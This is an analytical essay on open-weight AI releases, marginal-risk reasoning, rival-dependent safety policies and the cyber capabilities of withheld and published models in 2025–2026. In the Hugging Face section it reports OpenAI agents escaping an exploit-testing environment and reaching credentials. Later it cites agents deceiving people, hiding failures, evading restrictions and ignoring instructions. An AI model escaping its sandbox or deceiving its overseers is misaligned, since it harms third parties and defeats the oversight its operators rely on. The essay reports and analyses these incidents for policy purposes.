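The clearest evidence that DeepSeek could move its rivals is how they responded to its prices before R1. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, a model priced at about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, cut a price five days later. ByteDance then lowered the price of its best model to match DeepSeek's, and other large Chinese companies followed. Liang told his interviewer that he had not expected this and had simply set a price slightly above cost.

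R1's effect on other releases is harder to trace than its effect on prices, because a company can cut a price in a day but needs months to prepare an open-weight model. BestHub's *Why Open‑Source Is the Key to China’s AI Future* reports that Kai-Fu Lee, the head of 01.AI, credited DeepSeek with bringing China into an open-source era, and that many Chinese companies have published models since. But Lee has long supported open models, and his company and Alibaba had both published weights in 2023, so R1 probably sped up a trend that had already begun.

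OpenAI's response is better documented. On 31 January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions on Reddit. Asked about DeepSeek, he called R1 "a very good model" and said OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. When asked whether OpenAI would release model weights, Altman wrote that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that some of his colleagues disagreed and it was not the company's highest priority (reproduced in full in Willison, 2025). He did not mention DeepSeek in that reply.

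Two months later Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model. The company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that open models would help "US-led democratic AI" prevail over Chinese AI, while closed models protected America's advantage and prevented misuse.

*Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had previously cited the same rivalry as a reason for secrecy, saying it could not publish models because Chinese companies would use them to improve their own. Secrecy may not have prevented this, since there were signs that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on answers from OpenAI's o1. Once a Chinese company had published a comparable model, OpenAI also had less to protect by keeping its models secret, and it risked losing more influence by doing so.

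People in the industry offered Goldman other explanations for the change. Some customers, such as banks, do not want their data to leave their computers, and OpenAI had nothing to sell them. Meta had become the leading Western supplier of open models, and Altman mocked its licence when he announced his own plans. Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, thought OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill if it ignored developers who wanted open models. He did not think the company was mainly reacting to DeepSeek.

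The timing suggests that R1 influenced OpenAI. Llama had been available for two years without OpenAI publishing a rival, but Altman changed his tone within weeks of R1's release. Demand for open models was also growing, though, and Altman's reply doesn't rule out that the discussions began before R1. On this evidence, R1 more likely affected when OpenAI released gpt-oss than whether it would ever release such a model.

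### Testing gpt-oss at its worst

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether the published version refused dangerous requests. Such tests reveal little about what an attacker could do, because an attacker can retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore studied how dangerous an attacker could make the larger version (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

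OpenAI's researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they further trained copies of gpt-oss so that the copies hardly ever refused a request and performed as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not publish these copies.

The study was meant to help determine whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the level that OpenAI calls High, and whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with open-weight models. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it removes a major obstacle to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

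For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used o3, which OpenAI had already released without publishing its weights and had judged to be below High in both domains. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what a user might get by evading its safeguards. They also tested open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Domain | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
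|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three; about equal on tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Usually the best, often by a small margin; about 3 to 5 points ahead of an updated R1 on SecureBio's tests |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

The retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints.

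OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own staff, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already publicly available. They wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", but it is unclear from this whether a worse result would have stopped the release. OpenAI had announced its plans four months earlier, so cancelling would have been embarrassing.

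The biology comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, and an attacker could have retrained R1 too. But an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points, and the tests did not measure whether gpt-oss was easier to run or retrain than its rivals. In cybersecurity, the case for release relied on the model's low absolute ability, since nobody had compared it with other open models.

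Moonshot's Kimi K2 and a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came out during the study but after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its baseline does not include them. If SecureBio had started a few weeks later, it would have compared gpt-oss with more models, and the apparent increase in risk could only have stayed the same or shrunk.

### Ten small steps

OpenAI was judging marginal risk, the danger gpt-oss added to what already existed. Each developer that does this compares its model with everything already published, including models whose release earlier developers justified in the same way.

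Suppose a risk index measures the danger from the most dangerous model anyone can download, and it starts at 20. Ten developers each promise not to publish a model that adds more than 3 points. They then publish models one after another, each adding 2 points.

| Release | Index before | Index after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| 5th | 28 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
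| 6th | 30 | 32 | 2 | 12 |
| 10th | 38 | 40 | 2 | 20 |

The index has doubled, and every developer has kept its promise. Each developer's own policy would have forbidden a single release that took the index from 20 to 40. Nobody chose the larger increase or had to consider whether it was worth it.

Imprecise tests make this harder to notice. If the index's margin of error is 4 points, every developer can truthfully report that its model is indistinguishable from the best one already public. The total increase is five times the margin of error, but only someone who compares the tenth model with the first will detect it.

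Small gains in a test score can also lead to large increases in harm. Suppose a harmful project has ten stages, and a mistake at any stage ruins it. A model that gets each stage right 80 percent of the time completes the project in about 11 percent of attempts (0.8^10). The completion rate rises to 20 percent at 85 percent per stage, 35 percent at 90, and 60 percent at 95. If each release adds five points per stage, the third raises the completion rate by nearly three times as much as the first. Real attackers can retry a failed stage, so these numbers are only an illustration.

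Wallace and colleagues cautioned that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements", and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

But total danger can increase without anyone making a mistake. If each of the ten releases does 2 points of harm and brings 3 points of benefit, counting everyone affected, the world is 10 points better off after all ten. Accumulation becomes a problem when developers leave something out as they weigh each release.

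One way to do this is to treat a small harm as no harm. If each of ten releases does 2 points of harm and only 1 point of good, each is a mistake, but all ten pass a rule that allows up to 3 points of added risk. Together they leave the world 10 points worse off. A developer that checks only whether the added risk is small can't tell this case from the previous one.

Another mistake is to ignore a release's effect on other developers. Suppose every release adds 2 points and has a 50 percent chance of prompting one more. The first release then adds 2 points directly, an average of 1 more through the release it may prompt, half a point through the one after that, and so on. The total is 4 points, twice what the first developer would find by testing only its own model. Nobody knows the real probability, but if R1 did help to bring about gpt-oss, a full account of R1's harms and benefits would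 include some of those of gpt-oss.

### What holding back can achieve

A developer that withholds its model does not remove the models others have already published. When the tenth developer makes its decision, the index is already at 38. If that developer compared its model with the original 20, it would be counting 18 points of danger that it did not cause and cannot remove.

A fixed baseline would also forbid harmless releases. Suppose an eleventh developer has a model that scores 30 on the same scale, and a model that scores 40 is already public. Publishing the new model would leave the index unchanged, but a rule against anything more than 5 points above the original 20 would still forbid it. People would then go without its advantages, such as running on cheap computers or working in a neglected language.

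A limit on the total has a different drawback. If governments or companies agreed to stop at 30, there would be room for only five releases, and each developer would want to be among them. Those that spent longer on testing would lose out to less careful rivals. The limit could therefore make the race worse unless somebody decided which models to allow.

Keeping the weights private does not prevent a reaction either, because a rival can see that it is behind without downloading the model. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release, alarmed DeepSeek and prompted it to raise $7.4 billion. DeepSeek had previously relied on Liang's money.

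These objections are strong against a developer that is catching up, but weaker against one whose model would set a new record. The sixth developer in the example can keep the index at 30 if the others also hold back. A recent baseline shows what one developer's decision will change, while a fixed one shows whether the total has grown enough to call for a common rule or stronger defences. Somebody has to track that total, even if no single developer can act on it alone.

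### When a rival's release changes the rules

OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that defines High, it judges a model's biological abilities against the tools available in 2021, so a model doesn't stop being High because a rival has published something equally capable. But a rival's release can affect which safeguards OpenAI requires for such a model.

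The company added a provision for this in April 2025. It applies when another leading developer releases a system with High capability, or with the even more dangerous level called Critical, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, and it must meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
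- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented it as a response to changes in the wider industry. The conditions do limit its use, because OpenAI could not drop a safeguard without saying so publicly or let its safeguards become weaker than those of the rival that prompted the change.

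The weakness of OpenAI's provision is that the least careful company sets the limit. Suppose three developers with the same provision have safeguards rated 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, and a fourth company releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. Each of the three could then lower its safeguards to just above 3 if it showed that this barely raised the overall risk, which would be easier to show because attackers could already use the fourth company's model. If the fourth company then dropped to 2, the others could follow. They might not, since the provision doesn't require them to lower their safeguards.

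OpenAI did not need the provision for gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High, but the provision might matter more for a later open-weight model. Many of the safeguards the framework suggests for High models, such as monitoring for misuse and closing accounts, do not work on downloaded copies. If a rival released an open-weight High model first, OpenAI could cite that as a reason to do the same with weaker safeguards than it now requires.

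The framework remained in use in 2026, alongside OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring biological help.

In February 2026, Anthropic made its commitments depend on rivals. It had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One of its executives said that making such commitments alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An employee who led the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions of the policy had also included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other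 developers did not make similar ones. Many people had still understood the promise to pause as binding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes maintaining or improving its existing protections against helping people make known biological weapons. Anthropic will not promise to meet the stricter industry-wide standards alone. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It relaxed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, whereas OpenAI's provision requires a rival to act first.

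Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for some dangers. To decide whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it considers what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Later releases cannot make a new model look harmless by this measure, but they can still influence how much protection Anthropic is willing to promise on its own.

Anthropic also commits to following the stricter standards when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them. This could ease the race between developers. But if every company waits until it is confident about the others, it might be that none of them adopts the standards. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. Those bodies would need authority over all the leading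 developers, including those in other countries.

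## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 (2026): one developer withholds, another publishes

In April 2026, two months after Anthropic stopped promising to pause regardless of its rivals, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model could find flaws in software and write programs that attack them, and Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Several governments tested Z.ai's models, so the evidence about Anthropic's delay is much better than the evidence about OpenAI's delay with GPT-2.

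### Anthropic's restricted release

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model writes exploits. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and gives higher scores for more powerful exploits. The most powerful ones let an attacker run code of their choice. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview wrote exploits of this kind for 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model had written any, for two flaws and with the help of special software.

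Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on older tests. Epoch AI pointed out that both models scored near the maximum on many of those tests, which hid the difference between them. Based on newer tests, Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to write exploits.

Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Its security ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Other companies were training their models in the same skills, so Anthropic had good reason to expect them to catch up.

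*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not sell it. Anthropic instead offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave them usage worth $100 million at list prices and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

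### An export order, then two open models

By June Anthropic had two newer models. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos 5 was a version without them, for vetted organisations. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 within days. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, also from The Batch, puts the release one day after the order. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, gives the date as 16 June in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

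On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would publish the weights in about two weeks, after more security checks and work on its safeguards. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told the reporters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights.

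| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | The US government limited foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 13 to 16 June | Z.ai published GLM-5.2 with open weights |
| 16 July | Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service, and the weights eleven days later |
| 14 August | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights |

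If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic's announcement, which makes the head start a little over 20 weeks. The last two of those weeks were due to Z.ai's own delay.

### What defenders did with 20 weeks

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. It is unclear how many of these software makers had fixed by the end of August. The number fixed matters more than the number found, because users aren't protected until someone writes a patch and they install it.

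In the model by Landolt and colleagues, defenders take about nine weeks to get from a flaw to an installed patch. If the partners found 10,000 flaws at a steady rate over the 20 weeks and each took nine weeks to fix, about 4,400 would still have been unpatched when GLM-5.3's weights came out. The true number could be much higher, because a volunteer who maintains a free program can't repair a hundred flaws as quickly as one.

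Publishing a patch can also help attackers, since it shows them where the flaw was. ExploitBench recreates this situation by giving the model the patch as well as the flawed software. A high score therefore means a model is good at attacking people who have not yet updated. In April, Chmura expected more attacks of this kind over the following months. A longer head start helps against these attacks only if users install the patches.

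Z.ai did similar work with partners including Tsinghua University, Nankai University, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security company Qi An Xin. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as medium to high risk, whereas Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that over 1,000 were high or critical. Z.ai announced these discoveries on 14 August, so the partners must have begun well before the two-week delay.

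The totals from Glasswing and Z.ai can't show which model is better at finding flaws. The two groups spent different amounts of time searching different software, and they may have counted flaws differently. They may also have found some of the same flaws.

### How far open models lag

Evaluators usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that performed equally well, and count the months between the two releases.

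The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks in four grades of difficulty. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest, while the hardest required about ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's model matched one released five months before it.

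AISI also tested whether the models could carry out whole attacks on simulated computer networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has few such networks. The networks are also easier to attack than a well-defended company's, since nobody is watching for intruders.

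These results give a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that the new figure did not predict how soon open models would match the large advances Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and published its results on 8 July. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. To compare what the models could do at their best, it tested American models without their usual filters. GLM-5.2 was again similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, but its general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. GLM-5.2 also did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. Models may have seen the answers to public tests during training, so public scores can make a model look better than it is.

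AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The agencies called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

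In August, The Batch cited the Kimi K3 result as a sign that the alarm about open models might be exaggerated. The same article, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, reported that GLM-5.3 had more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, so a reassuring test of the best open model can be out of date in a month.

In September, CAISI estimated GLM-5.3's lag at about four months and called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of 6 to 7 months using Epoch AI's index, which combines several cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI has measured an average gap of four months in general ability since January.

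| Who measured | Open-weight model | Lag in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 in simulated networks |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 in simulated networks |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by AsiaOne, September | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

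The two figures for GLM-5.3 may be closer than they look. Because closed models improved in jumps, a tiny difference in score can move the estimate by months. Suppose the best closed model scored 25 in early February and 57 in early April. An open model released at the end of August with a score of 57 is less than five months behind. If it scores 55, it has matched only the February model, so it is more than six months behind. An evaluator who drew a smooth line between the two closed models would put the scores of 55 and 57 only a few days apart.

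A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much damage the gap allows or prevents. Defenders who can use the newest closed models have a large advantage if those models are much better than the ones from four months ago, and a smaller one if progress slows.

### Did GLM-5.3 catch up with Mythos Preview?

Fasano and colleagues compared how often the two models turned a vulnerability into a working exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the counts as 50 and 56 successes, each out of 410 attempts.

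A difference of six successes is small. If the two models were equally good and every attempt were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. Attempts on the same flaw are probably not independent, which makes the comparison even less certain. The result doesn't show which model is better at this task, but it makes a large difference between them unlikely.

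Anthropic has an interest in making an open rival look dangerous. But Z.ai's figures, which it published to show how good its model was, suggest much the same thing.

| Model | Score on ExploitBench | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | Z.ai, in Baptista and Chen |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | CAISI |
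| Mythos 5 | 78% | Z.ai, in Baptista and Chen |

Z.ai and CAISI ran the test differently, so the three-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

GLM-5.3 looked weaker at carrying out a whole attack, which takes more than writing an exploit. It completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. No open model had done better in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after being told not to. This is another reason for caution about its scores on public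 tests, where the answers may be in its training data.

GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with the April model in one important skill, but American developers had advanced further. Z.ai reported that its model completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

Fasano and colleagues also judged that GLM-5.3's safeguards were too weak to limit misuse meaningfully.

### What each company had to gain

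Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so both benefit when governments and customers regard open models as dangerous. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's announcement. He may have been right, but the warning also served OpenAI's commercial interests.

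Holding back Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales but also had some commercial advantages. The company could show the model to several of the world's largest technology companies and a major bank, and learn from how they used it. By August it was supplying vetted organisations with the model's successor, Mythos 5. A restricted release can bring a developer recognition and customers without giving rivals the weights. OpenAI's first GPT-2 paper similarly brought the company recognition before anyone could download the full model.

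Z.ai had different reasons. In January it listed in Hong Kong, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion, up from $7 billion at the listing. The July value was roughly 600 times 2025 revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect very fast growth. A company in that position needs developers to notice each new model.

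Publishing GLM-5.2 had brought Z.ai plenty of attention. KrASIA reported that the company's shares rose more than 2,000 percent between its listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 came closer to American models. But the shares closed 3.6 percent lower on the day GLM-5.3 was announced. Z.ai could still hope to gain paying customers, since it sells a coding service that starts at $18 a month and charges other companies for API access to its models.

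Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to Mythos. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X. "It must also have an open shield." It argued that a few closed companies should not decide who gets advanced defensive tools, and that small security teams and volunteer programmers need them too. It offered to check selected open-source projects for flaws and to give their maintainers access to its models.

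This argument is stronger for some defenders than for others. A small clinic that runs ordinary software mainly needs other people to find the flaws and send it patches. If a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in Linux, the clinic benefits without using Mythos Preview. But nobody at Glasswing will check a program the clinic's own staff wrote. To check that program, the clinic needs a model it can use itself, or a contractor who has one.

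Price also matters to such users. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a saving that attackers get too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best example for supporters of open models is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents got out of ExploitGym, an environment for measuring how well they write exploits, and reached some of Hugging Face's datasets and login credentials. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open model.

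Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, which publishes The Batch, concluded in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open models make defence easier. He accused closed developers of stoking fear to get rules that would hamper their competitors.

GLM-5.2 complied with Hugging Face's requests and ran on the company's own machines, so the stolen credentials and other sensitive records never left them. A closed developer could also have provided a model that complied, by checking in advance that Hugging Face was a genuine defender. Z.ai, Anthropic and OpenAI all now have programmes of this kind for some users. Keeping the records on the customer's own machines is harder without giving the customer the weights.

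The incident is weaker evidence for publishing GLM-5.3, because Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which was well behind the best closed models at writing exploits. Reading the records of an attack takes different skills from launching one. Defenders may therefore get much of what they need from an open model that is several months old, while the newest one adds more for people who want to write exploits. Nobody has tested how far this is true.

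It also shows that restricting access to a model protects outsiders only if the company can contain the model. OpenAI had not released the model that did the damage.

### Few signs of attacks so far

In October, Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the warnings had not come true. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco's summary, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

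The later results from Irregular and Japan's institute do not settle the matter, because both measured what GLM-5.3 can do in tests. When Reuters reported Irregular's results at the end of October, it also described at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any agent had escaped its operators' control. The studies describe failures of the agents themselves, so they are little help in judging whether criminals use the models.

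A lack of attributed attacks is less reassuring for an open model than for a hosted one. Anthropic was able to describe criminals and spies who used Claude because they were using its service. Z.ai cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. A victim usually sees only the attack, which may not reveal which model helped write it.

A lack of public reports is stronger evidence if investigators usually identify the model used in an attack. Suppose they publicly name it in one serious attack out of ten. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in three such attacks, there would be a 73 percent chance that its role had never been reported (0.9³). After 30 attacks, the chance would be 4 percent. Under that assumption, Lambert's evidence makes dozens of serious attacks unlikely but is compatible with a few. Criminals may also need more than a month to build a new model into their tools.

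In August, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack happened before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so the attackers could have used that model only through Z.ai's service or with early access.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks that a fairly good model that criminals can run privately is a more serious concern than brilliant exploits. Criminal groups have specialists who break in, sell access, move money and so on, and no single task holds most groups back. Such a model could help with all of these tasks. If Saxe is right, the danger grew in June, when GLM-5.2 came out, and tests of exploit-writing measure only part of it. The danger would also be hard to see in the record of spectacular attacks, because it might mean more ordinary attacks.

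Mythos Preview may have been less special than its reputation. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its own AI system did better than Mythos in several tests. If other tools already offered many of these abilities, both the protection from withholding Mythos Preview and the harm from publishing GLM-5.3 were smaller than they seem.

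### What the two delays achieved

Anthropic's restriction gave its partners over four months with a model that outsiders could not match, and they found thousands of flaws in software that almost everyone uses. This head start was worth the loss to defenders outside Glasswing only if the partners repaired enough of those flaws in time, and it is uncertain whether they did.

Anthropic did not control how long the advantage lasted, because Z.ai could publish GLM-5.3 whenever it was ready. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, with more training on longer and more varied tasks. As with the unilateralist's curse, Anthropic's restraint delayed publication of such a model only until one capable developer took a more favourable view of release.

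The announcement may even have shortened the delay by giving competitors a target. In June the Chinese security company 360 claimed that its Tulongfeng system was as good as Mythos at finding flaws. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and then advertised how close it had come to Mythos 5. Perhaps Z.ai would have done this anyway, since models that improve at coding tend to improve at hacking too. Anthropic also could not have recruited dozens of partners in secret.

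Z.ai's delay was much less useful. Two weeks is enough to run some tests, but far too short for most software makers to write a patch and get people to install it. During the delay, paying subscribers could already use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers, and Z.ai published the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash. It also spent the two weeks strengthening safeguards that anyone with the weights could later remove. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

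We can roughly estimate how unequal the delays were. Suppose, as in the earlier example based on Commey's waiting times, that a defender takes three months on average to find and fix its most serious flaws. The chance of finishing within t months is then 1 − e^(−t/3).

| Defender | Time before the weights came out | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partner, if Z.ai had published at once | 129 days | 76% |
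| Glasswing partner, with Z.ai's delay | 143 days | 79% |
| Defender who first got access on 14 August | 14 days | 14% |
| Defender without early access | None | 0% |

On these assumptions, Z.ai's delay adds three percentage points for a defender that has been working since April and 14 for one that starts in August. Neither delay helps the last defender unless someone else repairs the software it uses. These chances would be lower if attackers found another good model before August.

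A longer delay would have helped Z.ai's partners more, but defenders may not be finished by a fixed date, however late it is. A developer could instead wait until defenders had repaired some share of the serious flaws, with a final deadline so that slow software makers could not block the release forever. This would be riskier for Z.ai, because a rival such as Moonshot might publish an equally good model in the meantime.

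The delay may still matter as a precedent. Wagner called Z.ai's plan "a kind of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics", and said it showed that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. If other Chinese labs come to expect a delay before a dangerous release, one of them can wait longer without falling as far behind. The same argument about precedent persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2.

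### What the export order could reach

The 12 June order applied to American models, so it could keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own models. GLM-5.2 came out so soon after the order that Z.ai must have done nearly all the work before it. GLM-5.3 followed two months later.

The restriction might have slowed Chinese developers by making it harder to train their models on American models' answers, but nobody has measured whether this delayed GLM-5.3.

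Some Americans thought China lacked the means to catch up. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China did not have the advanced chips or the data for a competitive frontier model. In August GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index by the research company Artificial Analysis, three points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Z.ai reached that score without a new base model, so limits on chips had not kept it far behind.

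The order cut foreign defenders off from tools that might have helped them. It also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off, as The Batch noted when it reported the release of GLM-5.2. A rule meant to keep a capability from rivals can therefore increase demand for the rivals' products.

American restrictions also became harder to defend once a Chinese alternative was free. Ng quotes the investor David Sacks, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. About a week after GLM-5.2 came out, OpenAI made its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive. The timing fits a pressure that OpenAI and Anthropic anticipate in their policies, in which one company's weak safeguards give others a reason to relax theirs, but it does not prove that Z.ai caused the change.

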